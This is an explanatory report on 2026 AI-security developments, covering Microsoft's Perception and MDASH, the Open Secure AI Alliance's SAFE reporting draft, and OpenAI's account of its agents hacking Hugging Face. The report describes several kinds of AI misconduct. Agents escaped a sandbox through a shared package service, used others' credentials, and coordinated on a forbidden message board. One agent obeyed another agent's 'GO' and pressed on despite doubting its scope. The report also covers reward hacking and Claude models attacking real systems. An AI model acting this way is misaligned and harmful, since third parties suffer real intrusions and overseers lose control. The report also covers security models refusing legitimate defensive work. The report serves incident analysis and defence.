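MDASH uses one strong model for most of the reasoning, a cheaper one for most of the debating, and a second strong model for an independent opinion. If the debating agents cannot refute a finding, MDASH treats it as more credible. Microsoft's engineers can also add plug-ins with knowledge that general models lack. One helps agents build test files for the part of Windows that manages log files.

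The last stage is the most useful to the people who deal with the findings. An AI model can produce many plausible warnings about code, and each false one wastes a developer's time, but an input that crashes the program is strong evidence of a real bug.

### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is the first security model that Microsoft trained itself. It has 137 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (2026) that the model can handle up to 90% of MDASH's tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the hardest 10%. Weston told Axios that the model's share was roughly 95%.

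The model is not open-weight. Customers can use it only inside MDASH, and Microsoft has to approve them first. This arrangement is closer to OpenAI's trusted access than to the downloadable models that the alliance campaigns for.

The model may also refuse legitimate work. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) warns that the safeguards may intervene when a request is ambiguous, "even when the user may have a legitimate defensive goal". Hugging Face had run into the same problem with Anthropic's models two weeks earlier. Microsoft described its safeguards as a cautious starting point that it might relax.

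The model card also lists MAI-Cyber-1-Flash's ExploitGym score, which was zero in all three groups of tasks when the model worked alone with a simple harness. Microsoft had trained it for defensive work, not offensive work, so the result could mean that it refused, lacked the skill, or both. Microsoft ran its safety tests on an isolated network without access to the internet or live systems, a separation of the kind critics said OpenAI should have used.

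### What the results measure

Microsoft first tested MDASH in May, on Microsoft's own software. MDASH found all 21 flaws that the company had planted in a small practice program, with no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the program, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. MDASH also rediscovered known flaws in older versions of two Windows components, finding 96% of 28 in one and all seven in the other.

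Microsoft acknowledges that rediscovering old flaws does not predict how many new ones the system will find. The better evidence is that MDASH helped Microsoft's researchers find 16 previously unknown flaws in Windows' networking and login software, four of them critical.

The best-known result comes from CyberGym, a public test of 1,507 tasks drawn from 188 software projects. The agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. ExploitGym gives its agents such an input, so it begins roughly where CyberGym stops. A high CyberGym score is stronger evidence of skill at confirming flaws, which defenders need, than of skill at breaking in.

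Microsoft announced a score of 96% at the July launch. The Next Web's *Microsoft built an agentic security system* (2026) reported this as a lead of 12 percentage points over Anthropic's Mythos. On 13 August, Suleyman and Gallot clarified their post by adding two lower scores for the same system.

| Date published | Models in MDASH | CyberGym score | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Generally available models | 88.45% | Not specified |
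| 2 June | Not specified | 96.55% | Not specified |
| 27 July | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | Any crash, even from a different flaw |
| 13 August | The same | 90.4% | At least one of the agent's inputs triggers a known flaw in the test |
| 13 August | The same | 86.3% | The one input the agent chooses to submit triggers a known flaw |

The strictest of these scores is the one on CyberGym's public leaderboard. Microsoft's launch chart gave four competing models scores between 83.2% and 85.6%. If those scores followed the strict rule, Microsoft's lead shrinks to between one and three points. If they followed a different rule, the scores in the chart were not comparable. Microsoft says its strict score may be slightly low because it left out some doubtful crashes.

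MAI-Cyber-1-Flash also did not improve MDASH's test score. Microsoft writes in the model card that using it for 80% of the models in MDASH raised the score from 88.4% to 95.95%. But the 88.4% dates from May, and MDASH had already reached 96.55% by 2 June, according to Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times*, nearly two months before the new model came out.

The main gain was in cost, as the new combination costs about half as much as the best earlier version of MDASH, which used three OpenAI models. This saving is useful but narrower than the "50% of the cost of leading models" that Suleyman and Gallot promise at the start of their post. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) adds that neither the score nor the saving applies to Perception as a whole.

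Microsoft soon lost the top position. On 26 August the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a score of 97% and said the previous leader had scored 93.2% on 8 August.

### From preview to product

The preview of Perception opened on 3 August. Microsoft called it public, but Forrester and *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools* (Millward, 2026) described it as a private preview for selected customers. According to Foley, the preview was available worldwide, but only to business customers already testing MDASH, which may explain the difference.

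On 19 October, Microsoft extended Perception to cover a company's own AI agents. *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the new features assess how risky each agent is and can stop it from making changes, call in a person or shut it down. Microsoft calls the danger "agentic insiders", according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026). That danger is much closer to what went wrong at OpenAI than anything in the July launch, which mainly concerned outside attackers.

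Microsoft renamed the system Microsoft Perception on 17 November and made it generally available. Microsoft (2026) says one blue agent can now sort about 80% of the warnings a typical customer receives in Microsoft Defender, its main security product. That figure does not measure how often the agent is right.

The general release leaves out part of the original plan. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and one called the Recon Agent as generally available. It lists no green agents, which suggests that the repair work, the most ambitious part of the July announcement, was taking longer. Microsoft now says on its product page that green agents recommend actions, and people still have to approve the important ones.

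### Analysts' doubts

Perception depends on an accurate picture of the customer's systems, because its agents cannot protect what is missing from their records. Montenegro warns that intruders often get in through the parts a company has lost track of, such as forgotten accounts and equipment that staff installed without permission. The agents' records may have larger gaps for customers who use many non-Microsoft products, although Microsoft has since added information from some other suppliers.

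The demonstrations also focused on flaws in code, whereas many real attackers trick a help desk into resetting a password or persuade an employee to read out a login code. When Montenegro raised this with Microsoft, the company replied that the same agents could pursue stolen credentials. Montenegro found the answer reasonable but wanted to see the agents do this outside a demonstration.

Forrester is more concerned about the agents themselves. They do not always respond to the same situation in the same way, and when several work together, one agent's mistake can spread to the others. Forrester advises recording what every agent does and giving each one only the access it needs for its current task, and writes that "no one wants a repeat of the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident."

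Outsiders can also mislead an agent that has legitimate access. TechRepublic cites a Microsoft warning that attackers can tamper with a software tool's description so that an agent using the tool gives away data. This is hard to spot in the logs because the agent appears to be working normally.

According to tbreak's *Microsoft Launches Its First Cyber AI and Claims a 96% Score*, Microsoft's announcements did not explain what would stop its own agents from behaving as OpenAI's had. The criticism is a little too broad, because Microsoft did promise human control and left autonomous repairs out of the preview. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission, so a rule requiring human approval works only if agents cannot get around it. Microsoft published no test of that at the launch.

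### What Developpez.com reported

Developpez.com covered these events twice. Its first article, *Nvidia lance l'Open Secure AI Alliance avec 44 entreprises fondatrices*, appeared on 28 July. It reported that the alliance had 44 founding companies, deliberately excluded OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and followed the attack on Hugging Face.

The second article, *L'intrusion des modèles d'OpenAI dans la plateforme Hugging Face stimule des initiatives*, came out in early August. It reported that two OpenAI models had escaped their sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems, and that Nvidia and other technology companies had set up the alliance in response. It described Microsoft as supporting this move towards adaptive security, in which defences change as threats do.

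Most of the factual claims hold up, but two from the first article do not.

| Claim by Developpez.com | What the primary documents support |
|---|---|
| Two OpenAI models escaped a sandbox and entered Hugging Face's systems | Correct. OpenAI confirmed it, though one of the models did most of the work |
| The alliance had 44 founding companies | Probably too high. The Linux Foundation listed 37 organisations on the first day |
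| The alliance deliberately excluded three laboratories | Unsupported. The three were absent, but neither Nvidia nor the Linux Foundation gave a reason |
| Nvidia and others founded the alliance in response to the incident | Largely supported. Nvidia cited the incident when it launched the alliance |
| Microsoft supports a move towards adaptive security | A fair summary of how Microsoft presents Perception, but this is a different aim from the alliance's |

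The number 44 may come from a later version of Nvidia's growing membership list. The word "deliberately" is a more serious error because it presents an absence as a decision by Nvidia.

"Two models" is accurate but could suggest two intruders instead of hundreds of agents. Developpez.com could not have known this in early August.

### The link between the incident and the alliance

The claim that Nvidia and its partners founded the alliance in response to the incident is well supported, since the founders gave the incident as a reason.

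But the open letter that some of them had signed on 24 July shows that it was not their only reason. In the headline of its second article, Developpez.com wrote more carefully that the intrusion "stimule" (stimulates) initiatives in favour of open-weight systems. That wording allows for a campaign that had already begun, and it fits the evidence better than "in response".

### The link between the incident and Project Perception

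The headline joins Perception to the incident only with "et" (and), so Developpez.com did not directly claim that one led to the other. But readers could easily assume it did, since the article presents Microsoft's work as part of the same shift.

The dates rule out the incident as the reason Microsoft built Perception. Microsoft had introduced MDASH in May and connected it to Defender at the start of June. On 17 July, *Microsoft’s ‘Project Perception’ Could Challenge Anthropic’s Mythos in AI Security* (Curry, 2026) named the planned product, described its mix of models and low price, and credited the news to The Information. Hugging Face had announced the attack only the day before, and OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own models. By 20 July, McCann expected a launch before the end of the month.

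The incident also does not seem to have brought the launch forward, since Microsoft kept to the expected date, but it could have influenced how Microsoft presented the product. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gallot said at the San Francisco event that the world had moved to "autonomous AI attacking customers". The attack on Hugging Face fits that description, but Gallot did not name it. Microsoft's launch post does not mention the incident or the alliance.

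Suleyman discussed the incident in an interview with the Financial Times published around the same time. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, *微软AI负责人谈OpenAI“失控”事件* (2026), he called the incident an important lesson and a warning sign. He said such powerful tools needed extreme care and that precaution would matter more as models improved.

Those remarks were about how companies should handle their models, and Suleyman did not give the incident as a reason for building Perception. In the same article, Gallot explained the new products by saying that attackers already had powerful models, so Microsoft had no choice but to develop better ones for defenders. That argument would have been just as strong without the incident, since Anthropic's release of Mythos in April had already raised fears about AI that finds and exploits software flaws.

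Mostly journalists and analysts connected the incident to Microsoft's launch. The Stack listed it among the developments bringing AI agents into cybersecurity, and Forrester thought it made Microsoft's announcement more significant. Both described the incident as background to the launch, not its cause.

Project Perception and the alliance have MDASH in common but differ on openness. Microsoft's new security model is available only through Microsoft, and MDASH sends its hardest tasks to a closed model from OpenAI.

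The stronger connection between them may be commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic supply Microsoft with models and also compete with it for security customers. Montenegro argues that Microsoft joined the alliance partly because good open-weight models would weaken the two laboratories' pricing power. Perception is well placed to take advantage of that, because Microsoft designed it to switch to the cheapest model that does a job well enough.

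## August to December 2026: what the alliance has done since

On 4 August, eight days after its launch, the alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a system for reporting incidents that involve AI agents. SAFE is the main thing its members have written together. Most of the alliance's other output is software that individual members built, in some cases years earlier.

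### What companies would report

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation released the draft as a request for comments, so anyone can criticise it or propose changes.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), SAFE members would have to report any case in which an AI system enters or attacks someone else's system without permission, or breaches confidential information. They would also report any AI system that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission, and some near misses.

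A company would have to report an attack even if its model treated the target as a simulation. This rule would cover an incident Anthropic disclosed on 31 July. Three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet, and one attack spread to a real security company, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

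The threshold is much lower than in the California and New York laws, which did not require OpenAI to disclose the July intrusion. But SAFE would be voluntary, and government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026), John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, said of industry schemes like this that many were trying to set standards "before governments step in".

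Axios and Cybersecurity Dive list the proposed deadlines.

| Deadline | What the company provides | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | A warning | Affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notice of a credible data exposure | Affected customers |
| Four business days | An initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days | A preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative limits allow | The public |
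| 90 days | An update on repairs | Not specified |

The company would also have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions and the credentials it used. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) also lists software versions, records of who approved what, and a full timeline.

SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft's possible recommendations include blocking outgoing network connections by default, listing the permitted targets, having someone independent check the sandbox, monitoring agents in real time, and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear whether its task permits an action.

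An automatic stop might have helped in July, when one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face might be outside the scope of its task and then carried on. Blocking connections by default would have been less useful on its own, because agents can still get out of a sandbox that blocks everything except a package service if they can take over that service.

### Confidentiality without legal protection

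The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that the harness could serve as an agent's flight recorder because it has a view of everything the agent does. Investigators could use its records to work out which controls failed.

NASA's system also gives pilots a strong reason to report, because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Axios points out that SAFE has no such safe harbour. Its confidentiality would keep an initial report out of the news, but a court or regulator might still demand the records. A company that writes a thorough account of its own mistakes could therefore give its opponents useful evidence.

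Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams already exchange information about attackers, but SAFE depends mainly on companies reporting that their own agents attacked somebody else, which is harder than reporting that they were attacked.

### The July incident under SAFE's rules

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both followed SAFE's rules from the spring of 2026, some information would probably have reached other companies earlier. The table applies the four-business-day deadline to what each company knew at the time. This assumes the deadline also covers near misses, which is uncertain.

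| Date | What the company knew | Likely result under SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 May | OpenAI had not recognised its agents' activity on RubyGems and Hugging Face | No report, although use of other people's accounts would qualify |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff learned that agents in an ExploitGym run were using a message board | A near-miss report by 2 July, if staff had seen the danger |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident over the agents' takeover of its package service | A near-miss report by 9 July |
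| 13 July | Hugging Face had shut out an attacker it could not identify | A confidential report by 17 July, a day after its actual public disclosure |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion | A report by 24 July, three days after its actual public statement |

The near misses were the best chance for an early warning. A report on 2 July would have come nine days before the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. Other laboratories could have checked whether their own agents were communicating or taking over internal services.

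Hugging Face would have learned less from such a report, because nothing in it would have pointed to Hugging Face as a target. A duty to report near misses also depends on somebody recognising them, and the way OpenAI's staff responded to the message board makes it doubtful that the company would have sent a report on time.

SAFE might also have helped the two companies compare evidence before 20 July. If Hugging Face had found the address of OpenAI's package service by 16 July and shared it through SAFE, OpenAI might have recognised it within days. It could then have stopped the tests before 19 July, when the agents made their most serious break-in on OpenAI's own systems. But SAFE would have had to circulate technical clues within days, and the deadlines cover only how fast companies report to SAFE, not how fast SAFE passes the information on.

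The rules would have made less difference to the speed of disclosure after 20 July, because OpenAI told the public the next day, well before any deadline for a report to SAFE. Its July statements would probably also have counted as the preliminary report, which would have been due on 19 August.

The larger difference could have been in how soon SAFE's reviewers learned the details. OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board or the hundreds of agents that used it until 26 August. The reviewers could have asked about both a month earlier, since OpenAI would have had to preserve the agents' records.

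All of this required OpenAI to agree to take part, and it had not joined the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive says it is unclear how much support SAFE will get, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic are missing.

### More than 120 members

The alliance grew from 37 organisations to more than 120 in its first eight days. (SiliconANGLE's starting figure of about two dozen is too low.) Amazon and Visa joined on 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu Linux, joined in early September, according to Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026).

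Growth seems to have slowed sharply after that first burst. In late October, the list in Nvidia's launch post had 122 names. The list may be incomplete, since it leaves out the investment company BlackRock, which SiliconANGLE counted as a member in August. It also has separate entries for some subsidiaries and their owners, such as GitHub (Microsoft) and Red Hat (IBM).

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and JFrog are also on the longer list. JFrog makes the package software that OpenAI's models exploited, so its experience is relevant to SAFE. The draft invites toolmakers to take part, and its proposed review would examine whether a supplier had undermined protections that a company was relying on, as a flaw in JFrog's software did in July. But Nvidia's August list of contributions includes nothing from JFrog or G42, and it is unclear what either has contributed beyond its name.

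Membership does not appear to commit a company to much. The alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards, and help shape advice for policymakers, but sets no minimum contribution. Some members have made their own promises. Elastic, which makes search and security software, said it would contribute research, tools and "architectural knowledge". The reporting duties for companies that joined SAFE would be stricter, but the alliance does not present them as a condition of its own membership.

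OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still not members of the alliance in September. The Stack and Goodtech both report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out because he feared that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. However, Amodei expressed that concern in his July statement about the open letter. The two outlets may have mistaken his reasons for not signing the letter for a decision about the alliance.

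Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists all three companies as backers of Akrites, a related project with the Linux Foundation that coordinates the repair and disclosure of flaws in important open-source software. But Akrites does not replace SAFE's proposed reviews of what a company's own agents have done.

### The move to the Linux Foundation

Nvidia launched the alliance without publishing a charter or naming a governing board. Early critics objected that a group warning against dependence on a few companies would itself depend on Nvidia. They wanted a neutral owner and clear rules about who would make decisions.

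On 2 September, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which promised "neutral governance" and now runs the alliance's website and enrolment. This deals with the complaint about ownership and makes it easier for Nvidia's competitors to contribute, since they no longer have to help run a project Nvidia owns.

It is less clear who makes the decisions. After the move, the alliance's website did not show a charter, board, technical committee or budget. Linux Foundation projects usually have a charter, so the alliance may have one it has not publicised, or may still be writing it. Without a public charter, outsiders cannot tell how members vote, whether large companies get extra influence, or who would settle a dispute over SAFE.

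Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face, announced one day after the handover, made these questions more important. Goodtech argues that the handover removes suspicion that Nvidia wants to dominate the alliance. That may partly explain the handover, though Techzine reports that Nvidia wanted to give the alliance a single, open home.

Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face, though Open Source For You's *Nvidia Hands Over the Open Secure AI Alliance to the Linux Foundation* treats the company as already part of Nvidia. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control an important distribution point for AI. On 4 December, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and planned to keep the platform independent, according to EconoTimes'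 *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

If the sale goes ahead, Nvidia will own the company whose experience became the alliance's main example. Two of the five named companies behind the SAFE draft will also have the same owner. The Linux Foundation wants no single vendor to control SAFE's findings. It will be hard to judge whether SAFE meets that goal until the rules for choosing who runs it are published.

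### Drafts and finished tools

By early December there was no public sign of a final SAFE text, a summary of the comments, or a company reporting an incident through the system. The September handover seems to be the alliance's last major announcement. SAFE's deadlines are therefore still proposals.

The alliance has also published a short description of how to secure an agent. It separates the harness, which requests an action, from the parts that decide whether to allow it. One layer checks the agent's identity, the rules and any necessary approvals. Another allows, limits or blocks the action at the system it would affect. Other layers isolate a misbehaving agent, remove its access and undo its changes. This separation is sensible because an agent that takes over its own sandbox should still face controls outside it. But the description is only an outline, so companies can't test their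 systems against it as they could with a technical standard.

The alliance has adopted few rules compared with the amount of software its members have released. In August, Nvidia listed dozens of tools, some of which address problems that contributed to the July incident.

| Member | Contribution | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | OpenShell, which restricts what an agent can see and do | Available |
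| Amazon | Cedar, a language for writing rules about what agents may do | Open source |
| Uber | ADR, which reconstructs an agent's path from its instructions to its actions | Main parts open source |
| Perplexity | Numbat, which detects and records agents' activity on users' computers | Open source |
| Mistral | Shieldstral, a model that checks content for safety | Weights released on 4 August |
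| Okta | Examples of how agents can identify themselves to business software | In development |
| LangChain | Automatic switching to another model when the first one fails | In development |
| CrowdStrike | A version of Nvidia's Nemotron Nano model trained for cyber defence | In development |

SiliconANGLE describes Okta's work as something the company is handing over, but Nvidia says Okta "is developing" it.

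Uber's tool has the best evidence of practical use. Uber runs it on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day across 30,000 devices. OpenAI had no comparable monitoring of its ExploitGym tests in July. However, a tool built for ordinary office work might not suit agents instructed to hack.

Some of this software predates the alliance. Amazon released Cedar in 2023, and Microsoft released PyRIT, a tool for testing AI systems by attacking them, in 2024. Listing these tools together may help defenders find them, but the list does not show how many organisations have adopted one because of the alliance.

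The August contributions also included security models, which the first set of tools had lacked. Cisco released two small Antares models that help locate known flaws in code. In CrowdStrike's internal tests, its version of Nemotron Nano was 96% accurate at writing the queries that investigators use to search security records. Such queries would be useful in an investigation like Hugging Face's, but writing them is a much narrower job than the one GLM-5.2 did.

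## August to December 2026: OpenAI's full account and the response of laboratories and lawmakers

OpenAI was still revising its account of the intrusion while the alliance was drafting rules for reporting AI incidents. It first disclosed the agents' message board in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI published a full written account that changed much of the July story.

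### What changed between July and August

The table compares OpenAI's statement of 21 July with the post and technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August.

| Subject | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| The main model | "Even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, and "pre-release" | "Comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", and only for internal use |
| Who noticed | OpenAI's security team discovered the activity | Another internal team had seen signs of the problem in late May |
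| How the agents worked | No mention of cooperation | Agents from separate test runs pooled their work on a message board |
| The sandbox | "Highly isolated" | Agents could reach and exploit a shared service that had a way out |
| What the agents gained | Test solutions from Hugging Face's database | No improvement in their scores |
| Why they did it | Extreme focus on one test | Reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, forbidden communication, and goals picked up from other agents |

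The two descriptions of the model do not strictly contradict each other, because a model of similar scale can still be better at hacking. But readers in July could easily have pictured a system a generation ahead of anything on sale. The August wording is more worrying in one respect, because it means that a model similar in scale to one already available to customers did most of the damage.

OpenAI's July claim about detection left out everything before the alert of 19 July. Its technical report dates the first file that agents are known to have written to the package service to 20 April. The report also says that on 26 May, agents doing unrelated research used exposed credentials for other people's Hugging Face accounts to create a private dataset and run an application there. This was more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has no evidence that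 the May activity led to the July intrusion, and it may not have known about that activity when it wrote the first statement.

Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's August account. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in at Hugging Face, but not the warning signs in May and June or the agents' access to OpenAI's own secrets on 19 July. The public still depends mostly on OpenAI for information about the missed warnings.

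In August, OpenAI also placed more emphasis on the difference between its tests and its products. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of a commercial product. These preliminary experiments suggest that the bare test set-up contributed a great deal to the agents' behaviour.

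### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped some of its training for two weeks after the incident. The pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models that the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

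Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented the pause as following the hack. OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Either could have justified stricter security, so it is unclear how much of the pause the incident alone would have caused.

Most of the commitments in the August documents correspond to something that went wrong between May and July.

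| What went wrong | What OpenAI committed to |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through a shared service | Stricter isolation, with several independent barriers around high-risk work |
| Nobody monitored the agents' chains of thought in the hacking tests | Required monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
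| Staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June | A pause if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |
| Agents would not give up on impossible tasks | Rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely |
| An agent accepted another agent's "GO" as permission | Training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Leaders did not understand the importance of the message board | Clearer rules on when to raise a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart |

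The 30-minute rule is the most concrete of these. It would have required the staff who saw the message board on 27 June to have a reason for letting the run continue. OpenAI also aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system noticing a problem, so a severe case might run for about an hour. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the tests.

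However, the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and someone still has to pause the test. OpenAI says it is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

OpenAI estimated in hindsight that its improved monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use, which helps explain why a laboratory might prefer to limit it to the work it considers most dangerous.

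### What has resumed

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, two days after describing it as on hold. It disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), adding that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

By then OpenAI had built a new test based on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its commercial safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the July intrusion. It is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations unlike that incident, because OpenAI had been training its models against the specific failures it found in July.

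*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had got into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. The next day, OpenAI said its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, though it found no evidence that they had compromised any. The research lab Transluce separately reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

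On 26 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Two days later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, including about unauthorised behaviour. Such concerns had therefore continued after the August measures, although the Medicare case dates from before OpenAI introduced them.

As part of its response, OpenAI restricted Astra in ways that could also hinder defenders. In tests that tried to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate security work at launch, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced hacking abilities. These restrictions strengthen the alliance's case, because Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 in July after meeting similar obstacles.

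### What other laboratories found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, it reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It had reached two of them by then, and neither had noticed the break-in.

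The misconfigured tests were already connected to the internet, so these models had not broken out of a sandbox. The error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic run tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, but decided it was still in a simulation. It published the package, and fifteen real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

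Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases, which is sensible because the models faced different tasks.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a fourth break-in that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried it out in January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic might not have found it without the review that OpenAI's disclosure prompted.

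Meta reported in early August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in someone else's system during a test. TechSpot's *Meta becomes the third AI giant in two weeks* (2026) reports that Irregular had run that test too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu, attributes the incident to a misconfiguration by the testing company. Laboratories that use the same outside tester can therefore share a weakness. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) places Meta's case in a series with the others, but that does not mean the Hugging Face incident prompted Meta to look for it.

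The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a similar report on 4 August. Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, as it usually did for such tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute no longer does so by default.

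### Anthropic's changes

In July, Anthropic thought its three cases had more to do with operational failure than with misaligned models. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. It identified two alignment problems: models interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. OpenAI's explanation had changed in a similar way.

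Anthropic also disclosed on 31 August that it had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. The hacking tests and most of the training had resumed by then. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

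Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure as a reason to strengthen its sandboxes. It had already taken other measures. In April, after finding that its training tasks were becoming faulty faster than staff could check them, the company froze changes to those tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking and broken instructions.

Outside testers must now follow new rules when they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Their sandboxes should have no internet access by default. Instructions must state which targets and actions are off limits, and testers should confirm beforehand that a task can be solved. The last rule would have been useful for OpenAI's ExploitGym tasks, which were apparently impossible.

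Anthropic also ran an experiment that supports OpenAI's explanation of the July behaviour. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks in which cheating was possible, then placed it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to Anthropic and other companies. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

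This experiment is better evidence of cause than OpenAI's review of its own training records, because Anthropic could compare the same model before and after. However, Anthropic deliberately collected flawed tasks, and another AI model simulated the results of every action. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much it contributed to what OpenAI's agents did.

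### Real websites in October

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local government agencies. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and bypassed restrictions on data and limits in its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It considered these cases much less severe than Claude's earlier break-ins and said they had little effect outside the company.

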